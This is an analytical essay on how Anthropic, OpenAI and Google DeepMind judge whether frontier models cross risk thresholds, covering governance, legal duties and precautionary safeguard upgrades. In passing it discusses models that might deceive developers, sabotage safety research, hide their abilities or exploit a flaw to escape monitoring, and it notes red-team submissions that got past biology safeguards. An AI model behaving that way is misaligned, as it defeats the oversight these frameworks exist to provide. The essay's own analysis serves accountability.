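Anthropic had made the AI R&D-4 decision matter less. Both models already had the ASL-3 security that the threshold required, so the only remaining requirement was a written case about the risks of misaligned goals. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to write such a case, called a sabotage risk report, for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It could then comply with its policy without "difficult calls about edge cases".

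Anthropic published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, shortly after the model's release, to avoid relying solely on its subjective judgement about the threshold. Anthropic argued that the risk of the model's own actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". The report does not cover cases in which a person's deliberate misuse plays the central role.

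For safeguards, this promise was close to a default-to-higher-tier clause. Anthropic committed in advance to meeting the higher tier's requirements, and the trigger was a comparison with Opus 4.5, which is much easier to make than a judgement about a researcher's whole job. The promise was stricter than the clause in version 2.2 in one respect. A developer can avoid a default by showing that its model is below the threshold, but Anthropic would have had to write the report even if it had shown this.

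The timing was weaker than under a default, which would have required the written case before release. Anthropic published its report when customers were already using Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.5, the company completed only a preliminary alignment audit. It said it strongly believed it could make a case for that model at least as good as the one it had made for the older Opus 4.

Anthropic also avoided the follow-up assessment against the next threshold, AI R&D-5, which described a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. It had made only preliminary measurements of how much its models sped up its own research.

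The sabotage report did not make the original judgement unnecessary. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic used the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate entry-level research jobs to argue that the risk from automating any kind of research was very low. That argument still rested mainly on the survey of 16 people. A sabotage report can show that a model is unlikely to act against its users, but even a perfectly obedient model might speed up AI research too much for anyone to manage the consequences.

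In effect, the substitution applied the higher tier's protections against misaligned models by default, but it did not classify the model at that tier or apply the tier's protections against the risks of faster research. It worked because Anthropic already had the required security and could meet the remaining requirements in writing. A company would find this harder if the higher tier required security it had not yet built.

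### Measuring the pace of research

Since Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, it has had to judge whether a model could replace its whole research staff or help double the rate of AI progress. The evidence has therefore changed from tests of what a model can do to observations of the model's effect on the company.

In April, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model". The most important evidence was extensive daily use by staff, in which the model didn't seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The company conceded that the basis for this judgement was difficult to explain to others. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 remained well below the capability of the company's researchers and engineers.

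These observations are fairly good evidence that the models can't replace the whole staff, but they don't show whether progress has doubled. A model could speed up a research team a great deal without being able to replace anyone on it.

In its public August Risk Report, Anthropic reported that AI had produced a significant speed-up but not yet a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

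*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week assessment in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times that pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. With uncertainty this large, it matters little whether the best estimate is just below or just above two. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

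In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models covered by the report were low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold, which it described as an early warning. A model can cross such a threshold before the danger becomes serious, so a developer can have a good case that its models are safe for now without being able to rule the capability out.

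Anthropic has a reasonable defence of its best estimate. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. METR also acknowledged in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations. But this defence supports "probably not crossed" at most. A model with this evidence would have belonged in the higher tier under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but it stays below the threshold under the current policy.

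Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR published its findings, and again did not judge that the model had crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) cited METR's estimate in objecting to this decision, though he accepted the company's conclusions on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment. He complained more generally that the company collects a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". He also asked what biological test result would have changed the company's conclusion. The same question applies to AI research, because a result can rule out a capability only if some other result would not have.

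### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's findings on AI research

OpenAI still relies mainly on failure at proxy tasks to rule a capability out. It found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. It used five sets of tasks, including writing code for its own hardware, training small models and entering machine learning competitions. The most realistic set contained 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which was below the indicative threshold.

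OpenAI has kept this method usable by replacing old tests. It dropped a software benchmark that was becoming saturated and a set of research questions that included problems no model could solve under the test conditions. Failures on the new tests can again be informative, but OpenAI has less experience of how scores on them relate to real research.

The bugs are also a questionable proxy for the threshold. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches High if its impact equals giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A good engineer might also leave nine of the 41 bugs unfixed and still speed up the team considerably. Failing the test is therefore some evidence that a model hasn't reached High, but it doesn't rule that out. OpenAI did not include a staff survey or a measurement of how much Astra had accelerated its research, either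 of which would have been closer to the threshold's definition.

Google DeepMind reported in October on Gemini 4 Argon, finding that AI research had not accelerated significantly from end to end. This finding has the opposite weakness. It concerns the effect that the company's threshold describes, but a new model has had little time to produce that effect. A developer could combine the two methods by testing a model on unsaturated research tasks before its staff start using it, then measuring the pace of their work over the following months. The second measurement might show the model had been past the threshold since its first day of use, so the developer would need stronger safeguards while it waited for the result.

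## Who may declare a model ruled out

A staff survey or a score below a cut-off rules out a capability only when someone with authority accepts it as enough evidence. At Anthropic and OpenAI, and apparently at Google DeepMind, that person works for the company that built the model. The companies differ more in whom the decision-makers must inform and who can overrule them.

| | Anthropic 2.2 | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 3.1 |
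|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the case | Staff, in a Capability Report | In-house experts, in a Risk Report | Staff, in a Capabilities Report | Not named |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "governance function" accepts remaining risk |
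| Who learns of it | Board and Trust, before deployment | Board and Trust, after approval | A board committee has "visibility" | Not stated |
| Who can object | Staff and outside experts can comment | The same, and the Trust can request outside review | The board can reverse the decision | Unspecified "escalation procedures" |
| Who amends the framework | Board, after consulting the Trust | Board, after consulting the Trust | Chief executive or a delegate, on the group's advice | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes |

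### Decision rights at the three companies

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. If the two disagreed, the required showing had presumably failed and the model moved up a tier. If they decided to deploy, they first had to send the Capability Report, with all the feedback on it, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both bodies therefore had a chance to intervene before release, although the policy gave them no vote.

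In version 3.4, Anthropic moved that notice to after the decision. The same two officers approve a Risk Report and then "promptly" share it. But both the board and the Trust must approve the report if Anthropic thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk and its own case for going ahead relies heavily on adding little to that risk. A finding that a model is below a threshold doesn't need their approval, although it can also spare the company stronger safeguards.

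OpenAI separates advice from decisions, but its leadership (the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates) appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group that advises it. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew. The leadership makes every final decision and can do so without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". The board has an explicit power to reverse decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. But the leadership doesn't have to notify the committee of each decision before a release, so the committee may have to know what to ask about.

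Google DeepMind covers governance in one short paragraph. It describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, but names no post or committee. Elsewhere it requires the "appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before it releases a model that has reached a capability level. It does not say who makes the earlier finding that a model has *not* reached one, which keeps the model in the lower tier. A company of Google's size very likely has detailed internal rules about this, but outsiders can't check that the right people decided without knowing who they are.

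### Where the decision-makers have discretion

Much of the discretion lies in how developers interpret single words. Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.6 as "sufficiently" far from a threshold while describing the margin as unclear. Anthropic never put a figure on "unlikely", and Google DeepMind puts none on "distant", the word that lets it raise an alert threshold that a model has already triggered.

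A vague word can also allow a company to be cautious. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack refers to "many" hardened systems. In the expert-led tests that OpenAI described, Astra broke into one hardened browser and took full control of one hardened operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical classification could have argued that two systems are not "many". OpenAI considered these results alongside its benchmarks and concluded that Astra was Critical.

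The decision-makers also influence which tests count. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws. This was a good use of discretion, but the same freedom would let a company replace a test its model had passed with one it would fail.

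Outsiders could tell these cases apart more easily if companies announced their tests and cut-offs before seeing the results. Anthropic went some way towards this in version 2.2 by planning to describe, where possible, the results that would show a model was no longer safe to store under ASL-2.

None of the companies has set how much dissent counts. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic asked internal teams and outside experts for feedback on its reports, mainly to improve its future methods. It said it would "likely" ask for feedback before a high-stakes decision. It did not say how many objections, or whose, would stop it from clearing a model. When five of the 16 people in its Opus 4.6 survey gave worrying answers, the company followed up with them and then did not count any of those answers.

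OpenAI records the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. But that recommendation isn't on the company's list of what it will publish about a major deployment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying a model, which might not reveal that its advisers had disagreed.

### The arguments for and against discretion

Discretion is valuable because the tests are poor, as Astra's possibly contaminated score showed. The people who can spot such problems are usually the ones who ran the tests and read the transcripts, and most of them work for the developer.

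Insiders can also act quickly. OpenAI obtained its worrying results on Astra over a few days in August 2026, concluded one night that it could not rule out the Critical level, and told the public the next day. It also began pausing work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. A committee of outsiders would probably have taken longer.

The objection is that the people who make these decisions also answer for the company's revenue and release dates, while most of the harm from wrongly clearing a model falls on others. This matters even if they are honest. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he felt pressure to clear its models. People with a stake in the decision can reach the right answer, but those outside the company have less reason to believe it.

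These arguments apply to different decisions. Speed matters when a company has to move a model into the higher tier, because each day of delay leaves a possibly dangerous model with weaker protection. Clearing a model is rarely urgent except for commercial reasons. A framework could therefore let any one of several officials move a model up, but require all of them, including someone outside the company's chain of command, to agree before it stays in the lower tier.

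Anthropic already uses a rule of this kind for a smaller question. One of the two conditions for compulsory outside review is that a Risk Report is "significantly redacted", and this is met if any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that it is. The other condition is met if the company itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for AI research.

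Getting an outside signature would take time. Anthropic asks its external reviewers to comment within 30 days, which is too long for a developer that plans to release its model in two weeks. The developer could start the review earlier, or release the model with the higher tier's safeguards while it waits. If the safeguard is a filter that the developer already runs on other models, using it during the review would be a small burden. The case for an outside signature is weaker where the higher tier would stop development, because the reviewer would then be deciding whether the company could continue that work.

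### Changing the rules during a test

None of the three frameworks bars the company that wrote it from amending it while a model is being tested. Anthropic's board must approve any change after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides. The people who can clear a model there can therefore also change the requirements for clearing it. OpenAI's board could presumably reverse their decisions.

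On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. Anthropic published the amendment and gave a reason for it, but the standard became easier to meet just before the company had to meet it, and readers could not tell how far the deadline had influenced the decision.

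OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework 11 days after saying it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical under the existing threshold, so in this case it did not use its power of amendment to change the result.

A company can achieve much the same effect by interpreting its rules. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive resolve any unintentional ambiguity, and Anthropic promised to try to clarify the wording in the next update. After a watchdog complained about the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called the relevant wording of its framework "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report released with that model, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders have little chance to object to an interpretation that first appears alongside the model it benefits.

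Banning amendments during tests would go too far, because a company may learn from the tests that a rule is too weak. OpenAI's security changes after the Hugging Face incident could not sensibly have waited for Astra's assessment to end. A better rule would let stricter requirements take effect at once and apply looser ones only to models whose testing had not yet begun. If releases are frequent, this would delay a justified relaxation by one model, which seems a small drawback.

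### Published reports, outside reviewers and whistleblowers

Published reports let outsiders criticise a decision, though usually after the company has acted on it. OpenAI released Astra and its system card on the same day, 3 September 2026. Six days later it expanded the card's account of the limits of its alignment tests, and on 22 September it corrected health scores from a misconfigured evaluation. Neither revision affected Astra's tier, but they show that the final evidence can change after customers have the model, and that a public change log makes such changes visible.

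Outside evaluators can find errors earlier if the company invites them in time. OpenAI decides for itself whether to do so. It promises independent tests of a model's capabilities only if it judges that the deployment warrants them, and then only "when available and feasible". Its Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for an opinion. For Astra, OpenAI announced that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model.

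Anthropic has more detailed rules for reviews of its Risk Reports. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions and can publish their disagreements, provided they protect confidential information.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request such a review and to approve the choice of reviewers, so the Trust can obtain a second opinion even if the chief executive thinks it unnecessary. But the review may be private, and the policy doesn't require decisions to wait for it. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, which is after the two officers have approved it. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and says it may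 later require this, but the two officers would still have made their decision before then.

Employees may be the only people who know that a case for the lower tier left out a bad result. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was also one of the two people who cleared models. It promised a way to escalate complaints about that officer to the board. Version 3.4 offers staff more than one recipient, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer. A board member must be among the recipients of any report about the officer's conduct, but Anthropic makes no matching promise for reports about the chief executive, the other decision-maker. OpenAI also lets any employee raise concerns about violations and promises to investigate them.

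These channels work best for breaches of procedure, such as a required test that nobody ran. An employee who thinks the leadership misjudged a 23% risk may find that no rule forbade the judgement. A channel limited to "noncompliance" is therefore weakest where the framework gives decision-makers the most freedom.

### Legal duties to follow a published framework

California's SB 53 turns some of these promises into legal duties. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* reproduces the statute, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for violations. Because that is a small sum for these companies, the prospect of an investigation may deter them more than the fine.

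The law also makes the record harder to hide. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the developer to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, which, according to the California Legislature's summary of the act, covers specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk as well as violations of the law. An employee could therefore report a dangerous misjudgement even if the company had followed its own rules.

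The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories commit to implementing the frameworks they write. Under both regimes, developers write most of the commitments they must keep.

A company can also choose which document it uses to comply with the law. Anthropic says that it handles requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance frameworks and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for compliance and describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. A promise made only in the Responsible Scaling Policy or the Preparedness Framework may therefore not be enforceable under SB 53. However, a company can violate the act by misleading the public about whether it has followed its compliance framework.

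Whether a company can breach a clause based on judgement depends on what the clause requires. Suppose the developer with the mixed biological results declares its model ruled out, and the attorney general investigates. If the framework requires a signed report to the board before release and there is no report, the developer has clearly breached it. If the framework requires "strong evidence" that the model lacks the necessary skills, the attorney general can call experts to testify that a trial in which novices scored 1.6 times as high with the model as without it is not strong evidence. The attorney general would have an arguable case, but the developer would call its own experts and the outcome would be uncertain. A clause in the developer's policy that let its officers settle ambiguities probably wouldn't bind the court.

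If the framework requires only that the company "determine" the model's status by holistic judgement, a breach is much harder for the attorney general to prove. The developer has followed its framework if its leaders considered the evidence and honestly reached a conclusion, even a poor one. The attorney general would have to show that the leaders never made the determination, ignored evidence they had promised to consider, or didn't believe what they signed. Internal messages or a whistleblower might prove any of these, but a published system card hardly could.

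Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks therefore gives them a reason to write vague ones. A company that promises to treat a model as dangerous unless it has strong evidence to the contrary has a safer policy than one that promises to use its judgement, but it takes on more legal risk. Lawmakers could reduce this disadvantage of clear promises by setting minimum requirements for every framework, including who may clear a model, what they must show and whom they must tell before release.

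## Precautionary upgrades from May 2025 to February 2026

Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic applied higher safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, without finding that any of these models had passed the relevant threshold. A default in Anthropic's policy required this, while OpenAI chose to do it. In the same period, two Gemini 2.5 models reached Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, and the company released both without classifying either as past a Critical Capability Level.

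### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's most direct test of Opus 4 was an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the control group, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 (a less capable model released the same day), and 63% with Opus 4.

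Opus 4 therefore raised scores 2.53-fold. Anthropic had concluded that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule the capability out. This was sensible, because the averages had margins of about 13 percentage points. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.9.

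The trial could not have reached the upper threshold. The control group averaged 25%, so even if everyone using the model had produced a perfect plan, the ratio would have been only 4. The gain would have been 75 percentage points, which is also short of Anthropic's alternative criterion, apparently 80 points. With that control group, the trial could rule the capability out or leave the question undetermined, but it could not confirm that a model had the capability.

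| Test | Anthropic's lines | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8-fold or less is acceptable; 5-fold or more adds significant risk | 1.70-fold | 2.53-fold |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Concern if the model beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

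The other results were mixed. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in threshold on one of the two virology tasks. It did slightly worse than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the knowledge questions, but Anthropic considered that test unreliable because people graded it by hand. Deloitte's specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but they also found critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Every participant in the uplift trial made at least one critical error.

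Sonnet 4 was arguably undetermined too. Both its virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's method called for further evaluation, and participants in the uplift trial had used an earlier version that was probably weaker than the released one. Anthropic still released it under ASL-2, judging that it had not improved enough on Sonnet 3.7 to need a higher level. The company planned further tests but did not expect them to change the decision. That decision may well have been right, since 1.70 is far below 2.8, but someone reading the required showing literally could have asked for those tests before release.

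Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold for helping people who have basic training, and that it could not clearly rule this out. It said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, partly because expert testers thought the model unlikely to give substantial help to specialists developing new weapons.

Anthropic's public announcement, *Activating ASL-3 protections*, described the decision in two ways. It said that the company's policy required the higher standard for any model the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold, and also that the policy "allows" the company to err on the side of caution. The first description is the accurate one for a model in Opus 4's position. The announcement was also looser than the policy about removing the protections. It said that Anthropic might remove them if it concluded that Opus 4 had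 not passed the threshold, whereas the policy required the model to be sufficiently far below it.

Anthropic added a set of filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, with exemptions for vetted customers. It also added more than 100 security controls. One required a second person to approve access to the model's weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, which are so large that a slow connection would give the company time to notice a theft.

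Even under a binding default, the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic was still considering whether to extend the classifiers to the other three, and it continued to train its models to refuse dangerous requests in those areas.

Anthropic began preparing its ASL-3 protections long before it had results for Opus 4, and it had decided to use them by the time those results came back unclear. It published an outline of the planned measures in October 2024. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after the launch of Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would have these protections even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before it needed them and to start finding their faults. It then paid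 outside researchers to try to break the new classifiers while they were in use on Sonnet 3.7.

### The security amendment of 14 May 2025

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Opus 4. The old wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people the company had to defend against. A new footnote in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy excluded any employee who had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, though the standard still covered other staff.

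Anthropic called this a minor revision, which is accurate if only a few dozen engineers have such access. If most of the research staff can request it, however, the standard no longer covers the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic wrote that relatively few employees might be capable of theft, but gave no number.

On biological weapons, it argued that insider theft is not the most likely way for large numbers of people to get an unguarded model. On automated AI research, it was mainly concerned about models sabotaging the company from within.

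The biological half of this argument is weaker than it seems, because someone might steal the weights for money and sell or publish them, giving many people an unguarded model. Outside attackers can also take over an employee's account, and the standard still requires protection against criminal groups that might try this. Requiring a second person's approval helps against both insiders and outsiders using an employee's account, so Opus 4 had some defences against the insiders whom the standard no longer covered. Anthropic said it would keep improving these defences.

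Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the controls in place on 22 May would have met the older wording. If they would not have, Anthropic met the requirements of its default partly by reducing them. Otherwise, the amendment made no difference to Opus 4.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports evidence from tests and expert opinion. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but below the median expert's 42%. On virology questions, it did no better than earlier models, all of which had beaten the average human score of 40%.

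SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, found a clearer improvement. It chose ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. The agent did worse than o3 on two other sets of questions, but those scores were poor evidence of its ability because it had apparently stopped doing long research during those tests and begun answering after about 15 seconds.

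OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of one to ten. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, and thought that beginners would still need practical skills. Some of its mistakes could have delayed even a semi-experienced person by months. These findings left it unclear whether the model met OpenAI's High threshold, because that threshold concerns novices.

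A trial with novices would have addressed the threshold more directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025), which compares seven developers, lists one such trial at Anthropic and none at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI was investing in laboratory studies of novices at the time but had no results to report for this release.

As a precaution, OpenAI treated the launch as High, though it said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its previous models had been on the cusp of the threshold, and the company argued that recent improvements might each look minor but could together push a model over it. This approach guards against the "frog-boiling effect" that Anthropic also warned about.

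As a first safeguard, OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on research with both peaceful and harmful uses. A fast classifier then identified conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model selected which answers to block. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology-related content, and the reasoning model caught 84% of the answers it should have blocked in a deliberately difficult set. About a third of the answers it flagged in that set were acceptable, which suggests that legitimate users would have some acceptable answers blocked. OpenAI also banned accounts that sought help with biological weapons.

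Before launch, 16 specialists with relevant doctorates tried to defeat an early version of these protections. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. The company said it had reviewed each of the 16 and either fixed the problem or decided that the content was permissible. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing and warned that the system relied heavily on its monitoring.

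Most of these safeguards already existed. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published a month earlier, said that the company expected upcoming models to reach High and that early versions of its protections were already running on o3 and other models below the threshold. OpenAI had used that experience to improve its monitors and human review. It was still building a programme to give vetted scientists a less restricted model when ChatGPT agent launched.

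In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the company's next main release, as High in biology and chemistry, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT agent. The decision required little new work because the safeguards had already been in use for weeks. OpenAI later applied the corresponding protections across the GPT-5 family.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had met the security half of the High standard. Its system card for ChatGPT agent mentions additional controls to prevent theft of the version that does not refuse requests, but the public account concentrates on misuse. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review written the week after the launch, noted that OpenAI had not said whether it had High security controls in place. The review added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly have disproved such a claim. Anthropic, by contrast, published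 a table matching its measures to each requirement of the ASL-3 security standard, which gave critics specific claims to dispute.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

By late 2025 OpenAI expected to face the same decision over hacking. In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card, it rated that coding model below High in cybersecurity but expected later models to cross the threshold soon. In December it announced that it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High, though this did not put every new model in the higher tier. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*, OpenAI found its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, very capable in cybersecurity but still below High.

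On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, GPT-5.3-Codex. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI said that it lacked definitive evidence that the model reached High, but that it "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model was capable enough. This explanation is closer to a default-to-higher-tier clause than the one for ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI based the classification on its inability to rule the capability out.

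An outside test by the security company Irregular illustrates the uncertainty. The model was strong at bounded, well-defined tasks such as explaining a vulnerability, but weaker at planning a long operation, adapting to changing circumstances and avoiding detection. It completed none of the scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High label as a precaution that certain warning results can trigger. A developer that required proof of a complete attack would have left this model in the lower tier. But OpenAI's threshold also covers models that remove bottlenecks for human attackers, and strong results on individual tasks are relevant to that.

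At launch, paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI withheld unrestricted access for high-risk security work and did not immediately give developers full API access, which would have let them automate the model at scale. Security professionals could apply to a new trusted-access programme. OpenAI therefore had some safeguards ready at release and limited access where it wanted more protection. It later extended this approach to *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, its first general-purpose model with High cybersecurity protections, in both ChatGPT and the API.

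### The Midas Project's complaint

Days after the launch, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. At the High tier, the framework calls for safeguards against misuse and safeguards against a model that might deceive its developers, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put the second kind in place before deploying GPT-5.3-Codex.

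OpenAI told Fortune that the group had misread the framework. OpenAI interprets it to mean that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps without help.

The complaint has the stronger argument about purpose, because the duty exists to keep a model with strong hacking skills from escaping its monitoring. A model with limited autonomy is less likely to attempt a long hacking campaign, but it might need only one successful exploit to get past a monitor.

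OpenAI was right to call the wording ambiguous. *ChatGPT Agent* had already said the same about the triggers for these safeguards in July 2025, and had identified autonomy as apparently the main capability that OpenAI had in mind. But it also noted that OpenAI did not seem to measure autonomy. If that was still true in February 2026, the company's reading made a safeguard depend on a capability that it had no established way to rule out. OpenAI would then have treated uncertainty inconsistently, classifying the model as High because it might be good enough at hacking, but leaving out a safeguard because nobody had shown the model to be autonomous enough.

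OpenAI's reading would have excused even a model that was certainly High in cybersecurity, provided it lacked autonomy. OpenAI did not argue that a precautionary label carries fewer duties than a finding that the model has passed the threshold, so the dispute leaves open whether it accepts that such a label carries every duty of the tier. The company said it was "activating the associated safeguards", a phrase that doesn't specify which ones. Anthropic's default was clearer because it applied all the safeguards attached to the threshold.

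The same question came up again in July 2026, when some experts doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, after its models behaved in unintended ways (Fortune, 2026). By then, OpenAI had begun to cover the subject in its system cards, and the GPT-5.4 Thinking card has a section on misalignment risks and internal deployment.

If precautionary labels bring legal exposure, a cautious company may become reluctant to use them. Calling a model High invites others to check whether the developer has met every duty of that tier. When the model's capability level is undetermined, the developer can avoid that scrutiny by calling it "below High" instead. The fairest remedy is for the framework to list what a precautionary classification requires before a developer makes one. The company could then limit the duties openly and give its reasons,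 and would find it harder to add limits after a complaint.

### The Gemini 2.5 alerts

Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for the company's first CCL on help with cyberattacks, but did not find that the model had reached the CCL itself. The company thought a later revision might do so within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards and began putting a response plan in place, while keeping the model on the market.

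In August, Google reported a similar result for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. Google judged that in some scenarios the model had enough technical knowledge to trigger the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and discussed its evaluations and mitigation planning in the model card. It released Deep Think to subscribers of its most expensive plan on 1 August, two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent.

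Both responses were consistent with the framework then in force, which called for an assessment and a plan after an alert. They also show that a company's commitments depend on how it labels an uncertain result. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were treating a model in the uncertain zone as though it had passed the threshold, and then had to account for the higher tier's safeguards. Google said its models had reached a warning level below the threshold. Google may have read the evidence correctly, since an alert is supposed to go off early. But it committed itself to less, and users could not infer from the alert alone which protections a model had.

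### Later evidence and the absence of downgrades

Later evidence has not confirmed that Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 or GPT-5.3-Codex had passed its threshold when its developer moved it to a higher tier. Anthropic continued to describe its decision on Opus 4 as precautionary. According to Karnofsky, the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk in early 2026, by which time it had more capable models to study.

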